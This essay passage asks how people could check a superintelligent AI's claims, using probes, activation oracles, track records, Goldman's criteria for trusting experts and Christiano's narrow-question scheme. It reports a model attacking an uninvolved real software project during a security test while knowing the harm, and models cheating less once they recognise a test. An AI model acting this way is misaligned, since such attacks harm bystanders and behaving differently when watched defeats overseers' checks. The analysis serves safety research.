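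The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came just before or after the activations. None of the examples came from models with secrets, so the researchers were testing whether the oracles could do something they hadn't been trained to do.

The oracle named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, it uncovered a secret instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. But on one of the three kinds of secret, methods that didn't use the model's internals did better than the oracle.

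The researchers also used oracles to examine models trained to give bad advice on subjects such as money. An investigator using an oracle's answers typically identified the subject of the training, but didn't report that anything was wrong with the model. Most of these models behaved well on other subjects, so there may have been little more to find.

Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles often guess wrong without indicating uncertainty. An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that one may reconstruct the text the other model was reading and answer from that. Someone with the text could answer the same way without looking inside the model. If an oracle judged Plan B from a reconstruction of the water AI's conversation with the residents, it would only add another judgment of the AI's words.

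### What a probe can rule out

When a probe gives different readings in two situations, $s_1$ and $s_2$, the model must distinguish them. When it gives the same reading twice, the model may or may not distinguish them. Write $\phi(s)$ for the model's activations in situation $s$ and $p$ for the probe. Then Mahran's result is that

$$p(\phi(s_1)) \neq p(\phi(s_2)) \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(s_1) \neq \phi(s_2),$$

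but the reverse can fail. Suppose a model's activations are just two numbers, $(3, 1)$ under Plan A and $(3, 7)$ under Plan B. A probe that reads only the first number reports 3 both times and misses the difference. Real activations may contain thousands of numbers, and a simple probe reduces them to one, so it ignores nearly all the ways in which they could vary.

A probe can show that part of a model doesn't distinguish between two plans only if the probe preserves all the information in the activations it reads. Inspectors could preserve it by comparing the complete lists of activations for both plans. If the lists were identical, that part of the model wouldn't distinguish between the plans. But the lists will almost always differ, if only because the plans use different words, and the inspectors would still have to find out which differences mattered. A search that finds no sign of a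 bad motive therefore rules out only the kinds of bad motive it could have detected.

Inspection can still make deception harder. Mahran considers an AI that controls one source of evidence, such as its answers, while inspectors compare that source with others the AI can't influence. The AI can then mislead them only about distinctions that all the other sources miss. A probe counts as one of these other sources only to the extent that the AI can't shape the activations the probe reads. Lindsey asked models to write a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations represented the word more strongly when they were asked to think about it, so even these models had some control over their activations. But when asked not to think about the word, they still represented it more strongly than usual.

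### A sound judgement that didn't guide conduct

Even if a probe could tell the residents exactly what the AI believed, they would still need to know whether it acts on those beliefs. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. The model had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

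In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the person maintaining the project was real and uninvolved. They added evidence of this to the summary of its work that the model had made shortly before the attack. They then let the model continue in a simulation, or asked it separately about the situation.

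After about four additions, the model usually said that an attack would be outside the task and would harm a real person. Even after 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between answers and conduct when asked just whether the maintainer was real.

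These answers don't fit the usual picture of a lying AI, because the models correctly said that attacking would be harmful. They still attacked, and may not have applied this judgement while working on the task. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect Mythos 5 of "motivated reasoning". When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments for the answer that would let it continue the task. For example, it noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave that answer more often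 as it got further into the task.

If a superintelligence worked the same way, it might sincerely answer "no" when the residents asked in the abstract whether a plan like Plan B would be in their interest, then sincerely answer "yes" once it was carrying the plan out. A probe might confirm that the AI believed both answers when it gave them. To find out which belief would govern its actions, inspectors would have to examine it while it was acting.

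Newer models may have this problem to a lesser degree. In a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack in 60 per cent of runs, but its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. However, the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to recognise that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. The researchers also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, and didn't know how to verify either.

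### A good motive and its idea of good

If inspectors found a pattern in the water AI's activations that represented the residents' interest, they would still have to show that the AI's decisions depended on that pattern. Understanding the residents' interest isn't enough to show a good motive, because a swindler also needs to understand what is good for his victims. The inspectors could take a copy of the AI, make it believe that a treatment was bad for the residents, and see whether it dropped the treatment even when nobody would discover the harm. If it did so in many different cases, they would have good evidence that the AI was trying to serve the residents' interest, provided the copy hadn't noticed the tampering. Lindsey's experiments suggest that even current models sometimes notice such tampering.

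The consequence claim would still be unverified. The physician who bled his patient would have passed a perfect test of his motives. If a superintelligence was wrong about what Plan B would do to the residents, or about whether they would mind, examining its motives would not reveal the mistake.

The inspectors would also have to say what the AI was aiming at. They would call the pattern "the residents' interest" because it matched human judgement in cases that people understood. They could narrow its meaning by testing cases where the main theories of well-being disagree. If the AI would stop the adolescent from shooting himself, for example, it isn't simply trying to satisfy people's strongest present desires. They could also test how it values approval that a treatment itself produced. But some differences between the AI's concept and theirs might appear only in cases they couldn't describe.

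If they then tested the pattern on Plan B and the score was high, they would know that the AI sincerely regarded the plan as good for the residents, which they would also have learned from an honest "yes". The residents would still have to decide whether the AI means the same thing by "their interest" as they do.

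## Relying on an answer that has not been checked

If none of these methods can check the AI's "yes", the residents still have to choose whether to drink the water. Patients and clients often make smaller choices like this. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can sensibly choose between two experts who disagree about something she doesn't understand. He listed five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

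### Arguments, allies, diplomas and motives

Laypeople often can't judge an expert's argument, because only another expert could say whether its premises are true. Goldman thought they could still learn something from how two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. This is weak evidence even with human experts, since some argue well for bad positions. A superintelligence could presumably argue well for either side. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (September 2026), an OpenAI researcher predicts that models will eloquently explain how aligned they are and argue convincingly that people should trust them with power.

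Agreement from a second expert counts only if she would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. Its strength depends on the ratio

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first is right})}{\Pr(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first is wrong})}.$$

Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. For each follower the ratio is 1, so even a million followers agreeing with the guru adds no evidence beyond his word. Copies of the water AI would probably be like these followers. An AI built differently might not be, but it would help only if it could distinguish something the others couldn't, and the residents would need a reason to believe it too.

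A patient can infer from her doctor's medical degree that people who understand medicine have examined the doctor. Nobody is qualified to examine a superintelligence this way. A trusted AI might instead examine a slightly more capable one, which is a form of nested oversight. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) thinks it is an open question how far this can go, especially if the gap between the two AIs grows. People could also trust the resulting credential only as much as they trust the examining AI.

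Goldman's layperson can discount an expert who gains from being believed. The residents could likewise find out whether the company that runs the AI would earn more from one treatment than another. But they couldn't use the AI's own interests as evidence in this way until they had settled the motive claim, which is about those interests.

### A perfect record

Goldman thought a track record might be the layperson's best evidence. Anyone can later check some claims that only an expert can assess today. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Someone who has seen an astronomer predict many eclipses correctly has good reason to believe the next prediction, even without knowing how astronomers calculate the dates.

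Suppose the water AI has made 1,000 predictions about leaks, illnesses and lead levels, and all of them came true. Before that, the residents thought it might be one of three kinds of AI (the starting probabilities are invented).

| Kind of AI | Probability before | Chance of a perfect record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful on every question | 0.60 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Wrong at random on 1 question in 100 | 0.30 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 |
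| Truthful only where people can check | 0.10 | 1 | 0.14 |

The record practically rules out a careless AI. Either of the other two kinds would have produced the same record, so the odds between them stay at six to one. The residents should therefore think it slightly *more* likely than before that the AI is truthful only where they can check.

They can do better if the AI doesn't know which answers they will check. Say it reports on every pipe in town, and inspectors then choose one pipe in 50 at random and dig it up. If the AI lied about 100 pipes, its chance of escaping detection would be about $0.98^{100}$, or 13 per cent. Random checks give the AI a reason to be truthful about every pipe, including the ones that stay buried. They don't give it the same reason to be truthful about Plan B, because it can work out that nobody has a way to check that answer.

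### When the new case differs from the old ones

An AI's track record on questions people can check helps with questions they can't check only if the AI behaves the same way on both. Carlsmith discusses a closely related problem, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". He calls a situation safe if the AI has no real chance of successfully going rogue, and dangerous if it has one. Developers can test an AI in safe situations, but they need it to behave well in dangerous ones, where a single failure could be irreversible.

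Predicting behavior in an untested situation isn't always hard. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend, Bob, wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although Bob has never had one. He also imagines an AI that can press a button to get more computing power, which would help with nearly any task. Developers train it to leave the button alone, but its training never includes fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To predict what it will do when it meets them, the developers can also keep fans of three other teams out of training, then introduce those fans and see whether it still leaves the button alone. If it does, and it isn't trying to mislead anyone, there is no special reason to expect it to press the button when it meets Dolphins fans.

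The method works because meeting one team's fans is much like meeting another's. But Carlsmith points out that the step from safe to dangerous situations may be unlike any step developers can practise. Similarly, the residents can hold back as many checkable questions as they like, but none will show them how the AI answers when it knows they can't check. Safe tests also become scarcer as AIs become more capable, because a superintelligence that was very good at manipulating people might be dangerous even to talk to. Developers could try to convince an AI that it had a real opportunity to go rogue when it didn't, but Carlsmith doesn't think they can count on fooling an AI smarter than they are.

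Even an AI that isn't trying to fool anyone can be unpredictable. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI does whatever its model of the world predicts will work best. They ask what someone who sees only its behaviour and the results can infer about a new situation. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works for ordinary patients. Then a hospital gives it patients who also take a second drug that improves their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier results but make different predictions about these patients.

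| Patients | Recover with the tablet | Recover with the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will prescribe the injection to the new patients, and an AI with the second will prescribe the tablet, even though their records are identical. Both want the patients to recover, and neither is hiding anything.

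Observers can predict more if the new conditions were common among the old cases, or if they have watched the AI in several settings. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows only that some part of its environment has changed, and not how, its earlier behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

The AI may also be pursuing something other than what people measure. Bellot and colleagues consider how much better the AI thinks the injection is than the tablet for the new patients, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the AI cares about exactly the recovery that doctors record, its past behaviour shows that this number is at least −0.4. If it cares instead about its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' at least 90 per cent of the time when they record a recovery, the guaranteed minimum falls to −0.64. If nobody knows how the two ideas are related, the minimum is −1, so the AI's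 past behaviour gives no information. The residents may be in that position, since they don't know how the AI's idea of their interest relates to theirs.

These results show which decisions are possible, not how likely each one is. Someone can still reasonably predict the AI's decision if they have good reason to think its model is simple or its idea of health is close to the doctors'. But that reason has to come from outside the record.

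### An AI that knows about the test

The OpenAI researcher worries most that developers are losing the ability to see how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching, because models are becoming so aware of their circumstances. Developers will build situations that tempt a model to misbehave, and the model will recognise the test and behave well. The researcher thinks today's models may already be the most capable ones for which the results of such tests can be trusted.

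peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a result that fits this worry. In one test designed to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the test was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in only 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

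Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a difference in the other direction, with all six models they studied doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a correct description had the opposite effect to an incorrect one. So a model that recognises a test won't always try to look good, but its results may still be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

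Irving is more hopeful about alignment than the OpenAI researcher. But according to Reed's summary of an interview recorded in June 2026, Irving says that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but there is no compelling evidence that they will survive the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A record from before that transition would come from a different system.

### Accepting, refusing or trying it out

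Christiano described the residents' choice in an older interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that people can't understand. They can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse it for that reason. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

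How much trust the residents need depends on what they could gain or lose. Let $p$ be the probability that the plan is good, $G$ the benefit if it is, and $L$ the harm if it isn't. Accepting has a better expected result than refusing when

$$\frac{L}{G} < \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In the earlier calculation, a "yes" from an AI that was probably honest raised the residents' confidence in Plan A to 0.96. They should then accept unless Plan B would be more than about 23 times as bad as Plan A is good. When they also allowed that an honest AI might mean something else by "your interest", their confidence was only 0.81, and the limit fell to about 4 times.

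If the residents can't raise $p$, they can try to reduce $L$. They could treat one district first, keep the old waterworks running and refuse any change they couldn't reverse. Plan B makes such a trial harder to judge because it would have changed the people deciding whether to continue. The residents could set an end date in advance and let people who hadn't drunk the water decide whether to resume. They would still miss any effect that neither group could notice.

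### Leaving the broad question to later selves

Christiano and colleagues proposed this kind of caution as a general strategy in 2021. People would ask only narrow questions, such as whether they will be safe, fed and free to think. The AI would keep their options open, and they would leave everything else to their future selves, with each day's self choosing the next. Christiano and colleagues think answers to even the narrowest questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very powerful AI.

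Each person in the chain looks only one day ahead, so nobody has to judge a mind very different from her own. But ten years of daily choices is about 3,650 steps, and a mistake could enter at any of them. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong unnoticed, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 31 per cent. At 1 in 1,000 per step, it would be 97 per cent. Later successors could correct many ordinary mistakes, but they could not correct a mistake that caused them to approve of it.

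Christiano and colleagues' remedy for subtle manipulation is to average over futures that look equally good today. Suppose 100 treatments all pass the narrow questions, and let $V_j(i)$ be the score that the residents would give treatment $i$ after living with treatment $j$. The overall score of treatment $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{100} \sum_{j=1}^{100} V_j(i).$$

If residents who had lived with Plan B would rate it 10 out of 10, and those who had lived with any of the other 99 treatments would rate it 2, its average rating is 2.08. The approval that Plan B creates for itself adds only 0.08 to that average.

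This protection fails if most of the futures contain the same influence. If 60 of the 100 treatments altered judgement as Plan B does, the altered residents would be the majority. An AI that chose which treatments to include could arrange this. Averaging would also override a correct but unusual conclusion, a weakness that Christiano and colleagues admit.

The AI would predict all these choices, so the scheme replaces one broad question with a great many narrow ones about hypothetical people. Each question is easy to understand, but most are about futures that will never happen, so nobody could check those answers by waiting to see what happens. The residents could live through a chain and check each day's answers as they went, if they had the time and could still overrule the AI.

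By November 2026 Christiano doubted they would have either. He told Patel there was roughly a one in three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if developers didn't slow down. He also thought people would quite likely lose control of AI at some point if it improved very rapidly on the way there. According to Patel, he expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help with the next few generations of models. He hopes AIs will find a solution for superintelligence itself. People would then have to decide, like the residents, whether to accept an AI's answer about how far to trust AIs.

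### Whether the AI would have any right to decide

If the residents regularly followed the AI's answers, the AI would in effect govern their water. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that core requirements of good government are not met when they don't. John Rawls held that a government must justify its power with reasons that citizens can follow, which is impossible if citizens can't understand the reasons. Philip Pettit held that people are unfree whenever someone has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. A perfectly kind superintelligence would therefore still dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

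Joseph Raz's theory seems more favourable. He considered an authority legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons they already have. They don't have to understand how it reaches its decisions, only to assess its track record. But Rost points out that Raz limited this to cases where people can evaluate the authority's performance for themselves, so Plan B faces the problem with track records again.

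Rost also cites David Estlund's point that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to be in charge. The objection could therefore stand even if the AI's "yes" were true and the residents could prove it. The objection is weaker if the AI only advises the residents and they can refuse its advice. If that choice were real, they would sometimes refuse.

Rost tests a superintelligent authority with limited powers against six requirements and finds structural failures on four. Better institutions could probably deal with two of these, by restricting what the AI may decide and by making the arrangement more resilient. Rost thinks the other two, Rawls's problem of reasons and Pettit's problem of domination, need new political theory. Safeguards that work independently of each other for an institution like a central bank would also start to fail together for a superintelligence, because they all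 depend on people's ability to oversee it.

Asking narrow questions addresses part of the objection. Every resident can follow a justification like "The water is free of lead, and we can stop the treatment on Friday", and residents can assess the AI's record on similar claims. The arrangement would also resemble trusteeship, which Rost considers the model that best accommodates an AI with limited powers. A trustee has to act in people's interest, and those people have to be able to revoke the arrangement.

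But if 100 treatments pass every narrow question, the residents still can't understand why the AI chose one over the other 99. They could draw lots instead, but they would then lose any benefit from the AI's better judgement. Narrow questions also don't reduce the AI's power. To meet Pettit's standard, the residents would have to be able to shut the AI down and run the waterworks without it.

Residents who delegated decisions to their later selves would keep authority if they actually lived through the chain, because each day's decision would be made by people much like those of the day before. If the chain existed only in the AI's predictions, the residents would be obeying people who had never lived, with only the AI's word for what those people wanted.
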